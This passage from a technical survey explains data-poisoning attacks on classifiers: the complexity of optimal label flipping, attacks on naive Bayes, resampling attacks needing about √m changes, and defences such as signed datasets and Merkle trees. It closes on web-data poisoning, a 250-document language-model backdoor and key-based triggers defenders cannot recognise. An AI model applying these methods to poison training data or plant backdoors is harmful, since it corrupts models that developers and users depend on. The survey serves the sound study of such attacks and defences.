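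The paper's comparison with IP-Relabel, an earlier method that must know the learner, suggests that this difference matters. On SST, a set of film reviews, IP-Relabel found attacks for almost every test point. These attacks averaged 67 flips, against 1,758 for RobustRange, but succeeded less often (61%). On the loan data, IP-Relabel's attacks averaged 42 flips, fewer than RobustRange's average lower bound of 111. The loan comparison is only suggestive because the two averages cover different sets of test points, but a defender shouldn't treat the lower bound as a guarantee when the learner tolerates errors.

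### Learners that are easier to attack

How hard it is to find the best attack depends on the learner and the kind of change. *Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data* (Bian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker with one target can quickly find the smallest attack on naive Bayes, a simple classifier often used in spam filters. The attacker blanks out entries in the training table, such as whether an email contains a certain word, and succeeds if some way of filling the blanks changes the prediction for the target. Overwriting the entries directly would take the same number of changes.

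Naive Bayes is easy to attack because training it only involves counting. To score a label, it multiplies the label's overall frequency by how often each of the target's features appears among examples with that label. Suppose a filter has trained on 100 legitimate emails and 100 spam emails, and the target contains an invoice and an attachment. Forty of the legitimate emails contain an invoice and 50 contain an attachment, compared with 20 and 31 of the spam emails. Since the two labels are equally common, the filter compares 40 × 50 = 2,000 with 20 × 31 = 620 and classifies the target as legitimate.

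To make the filter block this email, the attacker has to close a gap of 1,380 between the two products. Erasing the word "invoice" from a legitimate email lowers the first product by 50, and adding it to a spam email raises the second by 31. Erasing it from 28 legitimate emails lowers the first product to 600, just below the second product's 620, and no set of 27 changes would be enough. Bian and colleagues' algorithm greedily chooses the more useful of the two kinds of change in the same way, and repeats the calculation for each rival label. The algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of examples times the number of labels times the number of features.

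With several targets, computing the same attack is NP-complete when there are at least three features. A single blank can help with more than one target, so the attacker has to find the smallest set of blanks that works for all of them. Bian and colleagues give a fast heuristic for this case, but it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest set.

### Hardness for the defender

Some hardness results about poisoning are about what the defender must compute and don't make an attack harder. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2025) studies a learner that attaches to each prediction a guarantee that it is correct if the attacker has added at most b examples and the true rule is simple enough. One of the paper's measures of simplicity is the margin, the smallest distance from any example to the boundary between classes.

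To compute this guarantee for a margin r, the defender must find the smallest number of training examples it could discard to leave the classes separated by that margin. Blum and Saless draw a network that links any two examples with different labels less than 2r apart. The defender must discard at least one example from each linked pair, so the discarded examples form a vertex cover. With two classes, every link joins one class to the other, and a fast method based on matching examples in pairs solves the problem. With three or more classes, the network can contain triangles and other loops of odd length, and the problem is NP-hard.

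An attacker can add harmful examples without solving this problem. For measures of simplicity that don't depend on the data, Blum and Saless note that the attacker's best strategy is to add nothing, because their optimal learner already allows for b false labels and any added examples can only rule out some of the alternatives the learner has to consider.

The hardness claim in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) is also about a defender's calculation, and its proof is invalid. In bagging, the defender trains many classifiers on different subsamples of the data and lets them vote. Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker fully controls any classifier whose subsample contains a changed example. They ask how many predictions the attacker can change at once with a given budget.

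The paper does not prove its claim that the bagging problem is NP-hard. It argues that the problem is NP-hard because it can be written as a binary integer program, a type of optimisation problem in which every variable is 0 or 1. Many easy problems can be written that way too. Finding the largest number in a list, for instance, becomes a binary integer program if each number gets a variable, exactly one variable must be 1, and the goal is to maximise the number whose variable is 1. Integer programming is NP-hard because some integer programs are hard. A valid proof would have to translate a problem already known to be hard into the bagging problem, but the appendix only translates the bagging problem into an integer program. The paper also says that a related problem, finding the fewest examples that influence more than half the classifiers, is NP-hard, but it only cites a book and gives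 no proof.

The claim itself is true, because a translation in the right direction exists. Take a network in which every vertex has exactly three edges, and ask whether it has r vertices with no edge between any two of them, which is a known NP-complete problem. Let each vertex be a training example, and each edge a classifier trained on the two examples at its ends. By changing r examples, the attacker can then reach 3r classifiers only if no two of the examples share an edge. Now add classifiers trained on examples that appear nowhere else until there are 6r − 1 in total, and suppose they all vote for the same label on a single test point. The attacker needs 3r votes for a majority, so it can change the prediction exactly when the r vertices exist. (If r is at most a quarter of the number of vertices, such a set always exists, so only larger values of r matter, and for those the original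 edges number at most 6r − 1.)

Even so, Chen and colleagues solved the problem exactly for two of their four datasets, each with about 35,000 training examples and 10,000 test points, in at most about 100 seconds. On the other two, both image datasets with ten classes, the solver ran out of time. Dividing the test points into groups and solving each group separately gave better guarantees than the unfinished calculation on the whole set. On CIFAR-10, with 50 classifiers and a 5% budget, solving by group guaranteed 8,694 of the 10,000 predictions, compared with 8,393 for the unfinished calculation. These figures are for the paper's improved form of bagging, which limits how many classifiers each training example can affect.

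### Good attacks without the best one

Finding the smallest attack is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every training set, but an attacker can work around this in several ways.

A small budget is one condition that makes the best attack easy to compute. Gupta and colleagues found that flipping two training labels can make a linear classifier label one image of a 0 as a 4. A training set of 1,404 digits has 984,906 pairs, few enough for an attacker to try them all. The problem becomes hard only when the number of flips can grow with the data.

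Data with few features are also easier to attack. Two sets of flips affect a linear classifier differently only if they correspond to different ways of dividing the examples. A straight line can divide 1,000 points in the plane in at most about a million ways, so an attacker could check them all. With 16 features and 1,404 examples, as in the digits dataset, the limit is about 2 × 10³⁷, which is far too many to check.

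An attacker can also settle for flipping more labels than necessary. For training sets built from networks, as in the NP-completeness proof, a simple method uses at most twice the minimum number of flips. The attacker picks any edge with neither end flipped, flips the labels of both ends, and repeats until every edge has a flipped end. The bound holds because the smallest vertex cover must contain at least one end of each edge picked. In terms of Succ, an attacker short of time can reach the same goal with a larger k. The factor-of-two guarantee depends on the structure of those training sets and doesn't extend to linear classifiers in general.

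The reduction also does not show that the emails or loan records an attacker encounters resemble the hard training sets. An attacker who wants to raise the error rate usually does not need to maximize it. The general polynomial-time attacks of Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, for instance, do not search for the best set of changes.

An attacker that can change features by small amounts can use gradients to improve its poison. It computes how a small change to a poisoned example would alter the trained model, and how that would alter the attacker's score. It then moves the example in the direction that raises the score fastest, and repeats. Early attacks of this kind assumed that the learner had reached the exact minimum of its loss. They solved a system of equations with one unknown for every model parameter, which takes a lot of computation for large models.

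In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided those equations with back-gradient optimisation. Their method trains the model for a limited number of steps, then goes back through them and adds up how much each depended on the poisoned example. Stopping early can lose little accuracy. Suppose the model is a single number that moves a tenth of the remaining distance to the average of 100 values at each training step. After 50 steps, changing one value has 99.5% of the effect it would have after complete training. But following a gradient may lead to an attack that no small change can improve, even though a very different one would do more damage. If the attack found this way fails, a stronger one may still exist.

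### How far exact solvers reach

An exact solver can determine whether a stronger attack exists, but so far only on very small problems. In February 2026, Sosnin and colleagues combined the attacker's changes, every training step and the final test into one mixed-integer program, in which only some variables must be whole numbers. They describe it as the first method to give exact guarantees for ordinary gradient-based training. The guarantees hold for one starting point and one order of the training examples, both of which the attacker knows.

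All the experiments used linear models, and the solver had up to an hour and eight processor threads for each problem. The largest training set had 320 examples. On Halfmoons, an artificial dataset with 100 training examples, the solver could prove that it had found the best label-flipping attack only for budgets of up to five flips. Brute force could do almost as well, since there are about 75 million ways to choose five labels from 100, and a linear model this small trains very quickly. There are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six.

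How hard a problem is for the solver depends on more than the number of choices. On the 320-example dataset, where the model predicts how a patient's diabetes will progress, the researchers report an optimal attack that changes 50 of the recorded outcomes by up to 0.5. There are about 10⁵⁹ ways to choose the 50 examples. The attacker wanted to keep the training loss, here squared error, high. Squared error probably made the problem easier because, unlike the classification loss used on Halfmoons, it can be written without extra yes-or-no variables.

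If the solver runs out of time, it returns the best attack found so far and a proven limit on the damage any attack could do. Sosnin and colleagues tested ways to improve both on the Iris flower dataset, with 80 training examples and an attacker who could replace eight. Tighter bounds on the program's variables helped the solver prove the damage limit sooner but had little effect on the attacks it found. A local search that swapped a few poisoned examples for clean ones and retrained the model each time found strong attacks quickly. The solver therefore spends much of its hour proving that no better attack exists, which an attacker doesn't need.

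## Does restricting attackers to feasible computation protect the learner?

Restricting attackers to polynomial time does not protect learners in general. Suppose a deterministic learner, which always produces the same model from the same training set, sometimes gets a certain test point wrong even after training on clean data. A polynomial-time attacker can then make it fail on that point almost every time by replacing on the order of √m of the m training examples. Finding the smallest successful attack is NP-complete, but this attacker does not need the smallest one. Polynomial time can still be impractically long, however. The attack with the most explicit proof would take far longer than the age of the universe on a training set of a million examples.

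Researchers reached this result in steps between 2017 and 2019. Below, μ is the chance that the learner gets the target wrong after training on a fresh clean sample, and ρ is the chance of failure the attacker wants.

### Tampering at random moments

In a p-tampering attack, the attacker gets a chance to replace each incoming training example with independent probability p, and may use only correctly labelled replacements. This is a mild version of the "malicious noise" that Leslie Valiant studied in 1985, in which the adversary could also use wrong labels. For example, a tenth of a spam filter's training messages might pass through a server that the attacker controls. The attacker can swap those messages for others but can't choose which messages pass through.

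Mahloujifar and Mahmoody introduced these attacks in 2017, and Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, made them more effective and simplified the analysis. When an example comes under the attacker's control, the attacker estimates how likely the learner is to fail if that example goes into the training set. It then keeps or rejects the example at random, with a higher chance of rejection when failure looks less likely. After a rejection, it draws a fresh example from the distribution and repeats the test until it keeps one. Against a deterministic learner, the chance of failure rises from μ to

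μ / (1 − p(1 − μ)).

Suppose a clean training run has a 10% chance of producing a filter that blocks a certain legitimate email. An attacker who controls a tenth of the messages raises that chance to about 11%. Raising it to 50% would require control of 89% of the messages, and raising it to 99% would require 99.9%. The attack runs in polynomial time, but it needs a constant, usually large, share of the data.

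An attacker who only wants to raise the overall error may fail even after replacing a large share of the examples. Mahloujifar and colleagues consider problems where some rule fits all the data perfectly and the learner may output any rule that fits. After the attack, about (1 − p)m of the examples are still unaltered random draws, and the replacements have correct labels, so the true rule still fits all the data. The learner therefore does about as well as it would with (1 − p)m clean examples.

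This protection holds only if the attacker cannot choose which examples to change. In the full version of the paper, an attacker who chooses after seeing the examples can make learning impossible by changing the same share of them. It could replace every example of a rare kind, so that the learner never learns to label that kind. A p-tampering attacker would be unable to change most of those examples.

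### Why a few well-chosen changes are enough

An attacker who can choose which examples to change needs to change only about √m of them because of concentration of measure, which coin tosses illustrate.

Suppose 10,000 fair coins are tossed and the result is "bad" if there are at least 5,064 heads, which happens about 10% of the time. A typical sequence has about 5,000 heads, so turning over about 64 tails makes it bad. 99% of sequences have at least 4,884 heads, so turning over at most 180 tails makes any of them bad. An attacker who changes at most 1.8% of the coins can therefore raise the chance of a bad result from 10% to 99%.

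Much the same is true of any other set of bad sequences with the same probability. To see why, let a sequence's distance be the fewest tosses the attacker must change to make it bad. Changing one toss changes this distance by at most 1. For any such function of m independent draws, McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance of falling t or more below the average to at most e^(−2t²/m). The same limit applies to the chance of rising t or more above it.

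Let D be the average distance. Bad sequences have distance zero, so they lie D below the average. Since their probability is μ, the inequality gives μ ≤ e^(−2D²/m), or

D ≤ √(m ln(1/μ) / 2).

The average distance is therefore at most on the order of √m. By the same inequality, at least a fraction ρ of sequences have a distance of at most D + √(m ln(1/(1 − ρ)) / 2).

Nothing in this argument depends on the draws being coins. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, applied the idea to training sets, which are sequences of independent examples. The bad sequences are now the training sets from which the learner gets the target wrong. With m = 1,000,000, μ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.99, the calculation above gives an average distance of at most 1,073 and a limit of about 2,590 changes for 99% of training sets. The paper uses an inequality by Michel Talagrand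 instead, which gives the slightly looser but simpler bound

k = √(m ln(1/(μ(1 − ρ)))),

or about 2,628 changes. That is 0.26% of the training set. Every replacement is an example that the distribution could have produced, so its label is correct.

The proof shows that a bad training set lies nearby but gives no quick way to find it. The attacker must have the whole training set and then search the sets close to it, which can take exponential time. Making changes at random does not replace this search. In the corresponding problem with a million coins, the attacker has to add about 640 heads to a typical sequence. If it turns over 1,800 coins at random, the gains and losses nearly cancel, and the chance of gaining 640 heads is below 10⁻⁵⁰. The coin attacker can instead see which coins show tails and turn over only those, but training examples have no such visible sign of which ones to replace.

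### An attack that resamples the future

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody asked whether an attacker could find the nearby bad training set in polynomial time. They call this the computational version of concentration of measure. The attacker receives a random sequence and must produce a bad sequence that differs from it in few places. It can draw new samples and test whether any sequence is bad.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody adapted their solution from cryptography. In a coin-tossing protocol, n parties each send a message, and the messages together determine a random bit. Kalai, Komargodski and Raz showed in 2018 that an adversary can nearly fix the bit by corrupting about √n of the parties. But their adversary needs exponential time and can't always choose whether the bit becomes 0 or 1, a choice the poisoner needs because it specifically wants the learner to fail. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody let the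 attacker see each message before deciding whether to change it, which lets it choose the bit's value.

The poisoning attack works through the training examples in the order they arrive. For each one, the attacker does the following.

1. It draws a number of candidate replacements from the distribution, with their correct labels.
2. It estimates how likely the learner is to fail if a given candidate takes this place in the training set. To do this, it keeps the examples it has already settled, fills the remaining places with fresh random examples, trains the learner, and tests the resulting model on the target. It repeats this many times and counts the failures. It makes the same estimate for the example that arrived, and for the case where this place is filled at random.
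3. If the best candidate raises the chance of failure by at least a threshold τ, the attacker uses that candidate, whatever example arrived.
4. If no candidate does, but the example that arrived lowers the chance by at least τ, the attacker replaces it with the best candidate.
5. Otherwise, it leaves the example alone.

Resampling removes the attacker's need to know which examples will arrive later. The attacker instead averages over the examples that could arrive. Once the actual examples arrive, it takes them into account in its later decisions.

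Tracking the chance of failure as the training set fills up shows why the attack works. The chance starts at μ and ends at either 0 or 1, because a deterministic learner either fails on the finished training set or does not. The examples the attacker leaves alone each move the chance by less than τ, with rare exceptions, and on average they don't lower it.

In the example with a million training examples and μ = 0.1, the proof sets τ at about 0.000023. A million random steps of this size typically add up to about 0.023, so they hardly ever lower the chance of failure from 0.1 to 0. The replacements also push the chance up. It must end at either 0 or 1, so it almost always ends at 1.

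The same picture limits the number of replacements. Honest examples leave the chance of failure unchanged on average, and each replacement improves on the honest example by about τ or more. The total improvement can't exceed 1 − μ, so the average number of replacements is at most about (1 − μ)/τ, or roughly 39,000 here. Theorem 3.6 allows some extra room for errors in the estimates. It states that against any deterministic polynomial-time learner, a polynomial-time attacker can raise the chance of failure on a target from μ to ρ with an average budget of at most

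(2/μ) √(m ln(2/(1 − ρ))).

For the example, this is 20 × √(1,000,000 × ln 200), or about 46,000 changes. That is 4.6% of the training set and about 17 times the existence bound of 2,600. Because this figure is an average, the theorem does not rule out one run in ten needing as many as 460,000 changes.

The theorem also covers attacks on overall error. The attacker chooses a threshold, such as an error rate of 5%, and raises the chance that the model's error exceeds it. The same formula applies, but μ is now the chance that the error of a model trained on clean data exceeds the threshold. The attacker can only estimate a model's error from a sample, so the guarantee applies at 99% of the threshold.

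### When the learner rarely fails

Because the budget in Theorem 3.6 is proportional to 1/μ, the theorem is useless against a learner that rarely fails unless the training set is very large. With a million examples and ρ = 0.99, the bound exceeds the size of the training set once μ is below about 0.46%. (A remark elsewhere in the paper reverses the condition on μ, but the condition is correct in Theorem 3.6.) Mahloujifar and Mahmoody give a failure chance of 1 in 1,000 as an example of a harmless-looking weakness that an attacker can amplify. At that value, the bound is smaller than the training set only when there are more than 21 million examples.

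The problem is that the attack measures changes in the chance of failure by subtraction. If μ is 0.001 and τ is larger, a single example can reduce the chance of failure to zero without triggering a replacement. If τ is much smaller, the attacker replaces too many examples.

*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) solved this by measuring changes in the chance of failure as ratios. The attacker replaces an example if a candidate would multiply that chance by at least e^λ, or if the original example would divide it by at least e^λ. A fall from 0.001 to zero is infinitely large as a ratio, so the attacker always prevents it. If the attacker knew every chance exactly, the chance of failure would never reach zero, and the attack would always succeed.

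To count the replacements, Etesami and colleagues follow the logarithm of the chance. It has to rise by ln(1/μ) in total, from ln μ to ln 1 = 0. Each replacement adds at least λ. The honest examples pull the logarithm down slightly, even though they leave the chance itself unchanged on average. For example, if the chance is equally likely to rise or fall by 10%, its average stays the same, but its logarithm falls by about 0.005 on average. In general, the pull is at most λ²/2 per example. If K is the average number of replacements, then

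λK ≤ ln(1/μ) + mλ²/2.

Choosing λ = √(2 ln(1/μ)/m) gives the lowest limit, K ≤ √(2m ln(1/μ)). This is exactly twice the limit on the average distance D. If D equaled its limit, even an attacker who searched for the nearest bad training set could not do better than that limit.

The table gives the average number of changes for a training set of a million examples. The 2018 figures are for raising the chance of failure to 99%, and the others are for raising it to 100%.

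| Initial chance of failure μ | 2018 attack | 2019 attack, with exact knowledge of the chances | Existence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46,000 | 2,150 | 1,070 |
| 0.1% | 4.6 million (more than the whole set) | 3,720 | 1,860 |
| 0.0001% | 4.6 billion (more than the whole set) | 5,260 | 2,630 |

A real attacker has to estimate the chances by sampling, and a very small chance is hard to estimate to within a fixed percentage. Etesami and colleagues therefore let the attacker give up if the chance of failure falls too far below its starting value, and they prove that this rarely happens. Their final theorem gives a polynomial-time attack that reaches a failure chance of ρ with a budget on the order of

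√(m ln(1/(μ(1 − ρ)))).

This budget matches the existence bound in *The Curse of Concentration*, up to a constant factor that the theorem does not specify. Unlike the 2018 budget, it caps every run. The theorem also allows changes to some examples to count more toward the budget than changes to others, and it covers data in which each example depends on the ones before it.

No attacker can reduce the number of changes by more than a constant factor against every learner, because the coin example requires on the order of √m changes. But the running time of the 2019 attack grows with 1/μ. An attacker who learns about failures only from test runs needs about 1/μ runs to see one failure. The attack therefore runs in polynomial time if μ is 1/m or 1/m², but not if μ shrinks exponentially as the training set grows, although the existence bound covers many of those smaller chances too.

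Etesami and colleagues prove that an attacker who tests only training sets close to the real one needs exponentially many tests, even though the bad training set it is looking for is also close to the real one. They prove the same for an attacker who fixes all its tests in advance. Their own attack tests training sets with entirely different later examples to estimate how much the current example matters.

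### What the attacker still has to know

These attacks save computing time, but they still require a lot of knowledge. The attacker needs oracle access to the learner, to the correct labels and to a sampler for the distribution. It must also know the target and the examples that have arrived so far, including the current one. Finally, it needs the learner's initial chance of failing on the target, which it can estimate by training on fresh samples.

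The attacker doesn't need to see inside the learner or know which examples will arrive later. The data-aware attacker in the existence bound needs the whole training set, but hiding later examples from an online attacker increases the budget it needs by at most a constant factor. This result doesn't cover keeping the whole sample secret, because the online attacker reacts to each example before deciding on the next.

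The attack doesn't need wrong labels either, so a defender who checked every label by hand would find nothing to correct. To stop the attack, a defender would have to prevent the attacker from inserting genuine-looking examples, for instance by accepting only examples with a valid digital signature.

### Polynomial but impractical

The most obvious objection is the cost of all the retraining. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody bound the running time of their attack by a multiple of

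m¹² ℓ / (μ(1 − ρ))⁵,

where ℓ is the number of bits in an example. In the running example, the settings in the proof call for about 5 × 10³⁷ training runs. At a billion runs a second, this would take more than 10²¹ years.

The proof is not optimized for efficiency, so a careful attacker could use much less computation. But even an efficient version of the 2018 attack would have to detect changes of 0.000023 in the chance of failure. This takes on the order of a billion training runs per estimate, and the attacker needs several estimates for each of a million examples. The 2019 rule requires detecting larger changes, of about 0.2% of the current chance, but each estimate still takes around ten million runs when that chance is 10%.

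Needing this much computation to attack doesn't guarantee that a learner is safe, because the figure is for a procedure that works against every deterministic learner. An attacker may have a shortcut against a particular learner. If the learner takes a majority vote among coin tosses, for example, the attacker can calculate the chance of failure with a formula instead of retraining. Gradient methods are another shortcut for many practical models, although they may fail.

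The theorems rule out the kind of protection that cryptography usually offers. A user of encryption can choose a longer key, which takes the user little extra computation but multiplies the attacker's work enormously. Doubling the training set multiplies the 2018 bound on the attacker's time by 2¹², or 4,096, not counting the time each training run takes. That increase may be an obstacle in practice, but the attacker's work still grows only as a fixed power of the learner's.

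### Learners that make random choices

The argument that the chance of failure must end at 0 or 1 holds only for deterministic learners. A learner that makes random choices may still have a 10% chance of failing after the training set is complete. In an extreme case, a learner ignores its data and answers wrongly at random 10% of the time, so changing the training set doesn't affect its chance of failure.

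The p-tampering theorem covers both kinds of learner. The attack raises the chance of failure by pν/(1 + pμ − p), where ν measures how much the chance of failure varies across training sets. For a deterministic learner, ν is μ(1 − μ). For the learner that ignores its data, ν is zero, so the attack has no effect.

Random choices therefore help only if they, and not the training set, decide whether the learner fails. Mahloujifar and colleagues note in *The Curse of Concentration* that an attacker can still raise the probability of any event that depends on the training set alone. For example, if 5% of clean training sets give the learner a better than even chance of failing, the attacker can make nearly all training sets do so. Random choices also have to be unpredictable. A neural network trained from a known random seed, with its examples in a known order, is deterministic for the purposes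 of the theorem.

### Learners that already fail sometimes

The attacks only amplify a weakness the learner already has. If the learner labels a test point correctly after training on any possible clean training set, the attacks in these theorems can't make it mislabel that point, because the attacker's replacements always produce a training set that could have arisen without an attack. An attacker who can choose among many targets will look for points on which the learner is already unreliable. Xu, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern for a different kind of attack on image classifiers, which succeeded much more often on images that were difficult for clean models to classify.

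The same restriction applies to overall error. Suppose a filter's error rate is usually about 1% and exceeds 1.1% after one clean training run in ten. The attacker can make the error almost certain to exceed 1.1%, or a threshold just below 1.1% if it has to estimate the error from a sample. It can't use these theorems to reach 20% unless clean training sometimes produces an error that high.

A very low chance of failure protects a good learner less than it seems to. Etesami and colleagues point out that standard learners' errors typically shrink as a fixed power of the number of examples, and the 2019 attack works even when the chance of failure is that small. In the table, lowering μ from 10% to 0.0001% makes the attacker's budget only about two and a half times as large.

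### Why robust statistics still works

Since 2016, robust statistics has had polynomial-time methods that keep their error small even when an attacker corrupts a constant share of the data, which is far more than √m examples. The attacks also seem to conflict with these results. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody answer that their attack starts from a failure that already occurs with some probability. Etesami and colleagues add that the robust methods estimate a distribution's parameters or limit a model's overall error, whereas the attack makes a yes-or-no event more likely.

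The coin example shows how both results can hold. With 10,000 tosses, 180 changes raise the share of heads by 1.8 percentage points. If the learner only has to estimate the coin's bias, this error is modest, and a robust guarantee that allows error in proportion to the corrupted share covers it. But if the learner must answer yes or no, and says "yes" when the share of heads is at least 50.64%, the same changes raise the chance of a "yes" from 10% to 99%.

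If a learner relies on averages over m training examples, an attacker who changes √m of them can shift an average by about 1/√m, roughly as much as it varies by chance from one sample to the next. The attacker can therefore decide outcomes that would otherwise depend on which examples happened to be sampled. To overturn an answer that the data support by a wide margin, the attacker must change a much larger share of the training set, no matter how much computing time is available.

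## Can cryptography make an attack infeasible?

Cryptography can make it infeasible to change training data after a trusted party has signed them, but it doesn't remove poison that got in earlier. It has been proved that cryptography can protect a classifier from every feasible attack on test inputs, but nobody seems to have proved anything comparable for poisoning. For one kind of backdoor, cryptographic hardness hinders the attacker, who can't plant a trigger condition that is too hard to learn.

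### Digital signatures

A digital signature is a string of bits attached to a message. It shows who approved the message and that nobody has changed it since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) describes a system in which only the holder of a private key can make a signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. Each signature is valid for only one message, so changing a word of the message makes the signature invalid.

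Limited computing time stops a forger. The public key and the message determine which signatures are valid, so a forger with unlimited time could try every string of bits until one passed the check. If signatures are 128 bits long, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ strings, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. In terms of Succ, the forger's view V contains all the information it needs, but its time T is too short. By contrast, no amount of computing reveals which examples were drawn for a secret training set.

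The guarantee depends on the signer keeping the private key secret and on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist.

### A classifier that only an unbounded attacker can fool

In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) used signatures to build a classifier that can't feasibly be fooled, though an attacker with unlimited time can fool it. In their setting, the learner trains on clean data, and the attacker then alters a few bits of a test input to get a wrong label.

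The construction starts from any classifier that makes few errors on ordinary inputs but is easy to fool. It adds to each input x a signature of x and the public key that checks this signature. If the signature is valid, the new classifier labels x as the original would. Otherwise, it reports tampering. The attacker wins only if it gets a wrong label without triggering that report.

Garg and colleagues generate a new key pair for every input. A single key pair would be simpler, but the learner would then need to receive the public key separately from its training examples, and anyone who could send it that key could send it a robust classifier instead. With a new key pair for each input, the attacker can try generating its own key pair, signing an altered input and swapping in its own public key. To prevent the swap, they write the public key in an error-correcting code, a longer form from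 which a decoder can recover the key even if many of the bits are wrong.

Suppose the coded key has 10,000 bits, the decoder tolerates 1,000 errors, the signature has 128 bits, and flipping 20 bits of x makes the old classifier misclassify it. An attacker who may change 1,000 bits can't replace the key and can't feasibly sign an altered x with the existing key, so the attack succeeds at about the old classifier's ordinary error rate. An attacker with unlimited time can flip the 20 bits, search for a valid signature, and succeed after changing at most 148 bits.

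Garg and colleagues start from a problem for which no polynomial-time learner can find a classifier that resists unbounded attackers. Such problems exist if one-way functions do. For other problems, a better classifier might resist both unbounded and feasible attackers, which would make the signatures unnecessary. After they add the signatures, every polynomial-time learner still produces a classifier that an unbounded attacker can fool, but there is a classifier that feasible attackers can't fool.

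Some classifiers, such as one that reads traffic signs for a car, have to give a label even when they suspect tampering. The paper's second construction is for these classifiers. In it, the correct label is 1 if the input contains a valid signature and 0 if it doesn't. Inputs with label 1 contain many copies of the signature, so the attacker can't spoil them all within its budget. Changing a 0 to a 1 requires forging a signature, which only a computationally unbounded attacker can do. This task is more artificial than the first because the label only indicates whether the input contains a valid signature.

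Both constructions require signed inputs, which photographs of traffic signs are not. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can protect a classifier on a natural problem such as image classification.

### Is there a counterpart for poisoning?

The construction does not protect against poisoning. Because each input has its own key pair, anyone can produce a correctly signed example. This is harmless when the attacker may change only a small part of one input. But a poisoner may replace a limited number of whole examples, including their signatures and keys. The polynomial-time attack of Mahloujifar and Mahmoody replaces examples in this way, and it works for any distribution the attacker can sample from.

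In 2021, Deng and colleagues described the work of Garg and colleagues as separating attackers by computing power for adversarial examples, and left open whether the same could be done for poisoning. No published proof seems to have settled the question since.

It is easy, though, to contrive a learner for which cryptography makes an attack infeasible. A learner that a single bad example can't harm could be modified to output a useless model if any training example contains a valid signature of the word "fail" under a fixed public key whose private key nobody has kept. An attacker with unlimited time can forge the signature and ruin the model with one example, but an attacker limited to feasible computation can't. This doesn't conflict with the general polynomial-time attacks, because their running time grows as the learner's chance of failing on clean data shrinks, and here that chance is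 extremely small.

The example shows that Succ can depend on T even when V and k are fixed. It is useless as a defence because deleting the rule would make the learner safe from both attackers. A useful result would resemble the stronger result for test inputs. It would need a task on which every feasible learner is vulnerable to an unbounded poisoner, but some learner resists every feasible poisoner.

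Any defense that relies on attackers' limited computing power would need problems that are hard to solve in typical cases as well as in the worst case. Garg and colleagues prove this for attacks that change test inputs. If efficient attackers succeed noticeably less often than attackers with unlimited computing power, the defender can generate puzzles that almost always have a solution but that no efficient algorithm can solve. To make a puzzle, the defender trains a classifier, draws a test input, and asks for a small change to it that produces a wrong label. Anyone can check a proposed answer quickly, so the puzzle is in NP.

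If the learner is deterministic and runs in polynomial time, an attacker can check a candidate training set by training on it once. So if every problem in NP had a polynomial-time algorithm, a data-aware attacker could find a successful attack in polynomial time whenever one existed. NP-completeness results like the one for label flipping don't provide the protection that signatures do, because they only show that some training sets are hard to attack, whereas forging a signature is hard for nearly every key the signer might generate.

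### Signing the training data

In practice, a defender can sign the training data. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) proposes signing each example together with its label, so that any later change to either invalidates the signature. If an attacker poisons new data, the defender can go back to an earlier version known to be good.

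Signing each record separately doesn't reveal whether records are missing or repeated. An attacker who breaks into the database could delete signed examples near the boundary between two classes, as in the deletion attack that Deng and colleagues analysed, or copy some examples many times. The defender can prevent this by using one signature for the whole set.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) uses a Merkle tree, which is built from hashes, to detect changes to a set of sound recordings. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same string. The tree combines the hashes of individual records in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one hash is left, called the root, which the owner signs. Flipping a single label changes the root. Before training, the program recomputes the root and stops if it differs from the signed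 one. Checking that one record belongs to a set of a million takes about 20 hashes. The owner can also publish the root in a log that allows additions but no changes, so that nobody can later alter the data unnoticed.

Whether hashes and signatures help depends on when the poison arrives. Joint guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published with American, British and New Zealand agencies describes two attacks on data from the web:

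- In split-view poisoning, the dataset is a list of web addresses, and the attacker buys expired domains on the list and replaces their content. This can cost as little as $60. If the people who compiled the list recorded a hash of each item, anyone who downloads the data can detect the replacement.
- In front-running, the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot captures the edit before anyone can correct it. According to the guidance, an attacker could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. A hash of the snapshot doesn't help, because the poison is already in it. The guidance suggests taking snapshots at random times instead.

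Raff and colleagues point out that an attacker can also alter examples before anyone labels them, get hired as a labeller, or do both. Giving each example to several labellers makes an attack by a hired labeller harder. An insider with access to the private key can sign anything.

Signing also doesn't stop an attacker whose poisoned data is collected in the normal way. The victim did receive the dictionary emails that ruined the spam filter, so a system that signed all incoming mail would have signed them too. The same is true of the 250 documents that plant a backdoor in a language model if the attacker publishes them before the developer collects its training text. A signature can prove where a document came from and that it hasn't changed since it was signed, but the developer still has to decide whether to trust the source.

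### Backdoors that are too hard to plant

A backdoor attacker might want to use cryptography to make triggers that a defender can't recognise. A trigger is a hidden condition, such as a fixed phrase, that makes the model produce the attacker's chosen output. A defender who discovers a fixed phrase can block it. But suppose each message needs its own code at the end to trigger the backdoor, and computing that code requires a secret key. The attacker could then make a new trigger for every message, and even a defender who had seen thousands of them could not recognise the next one.

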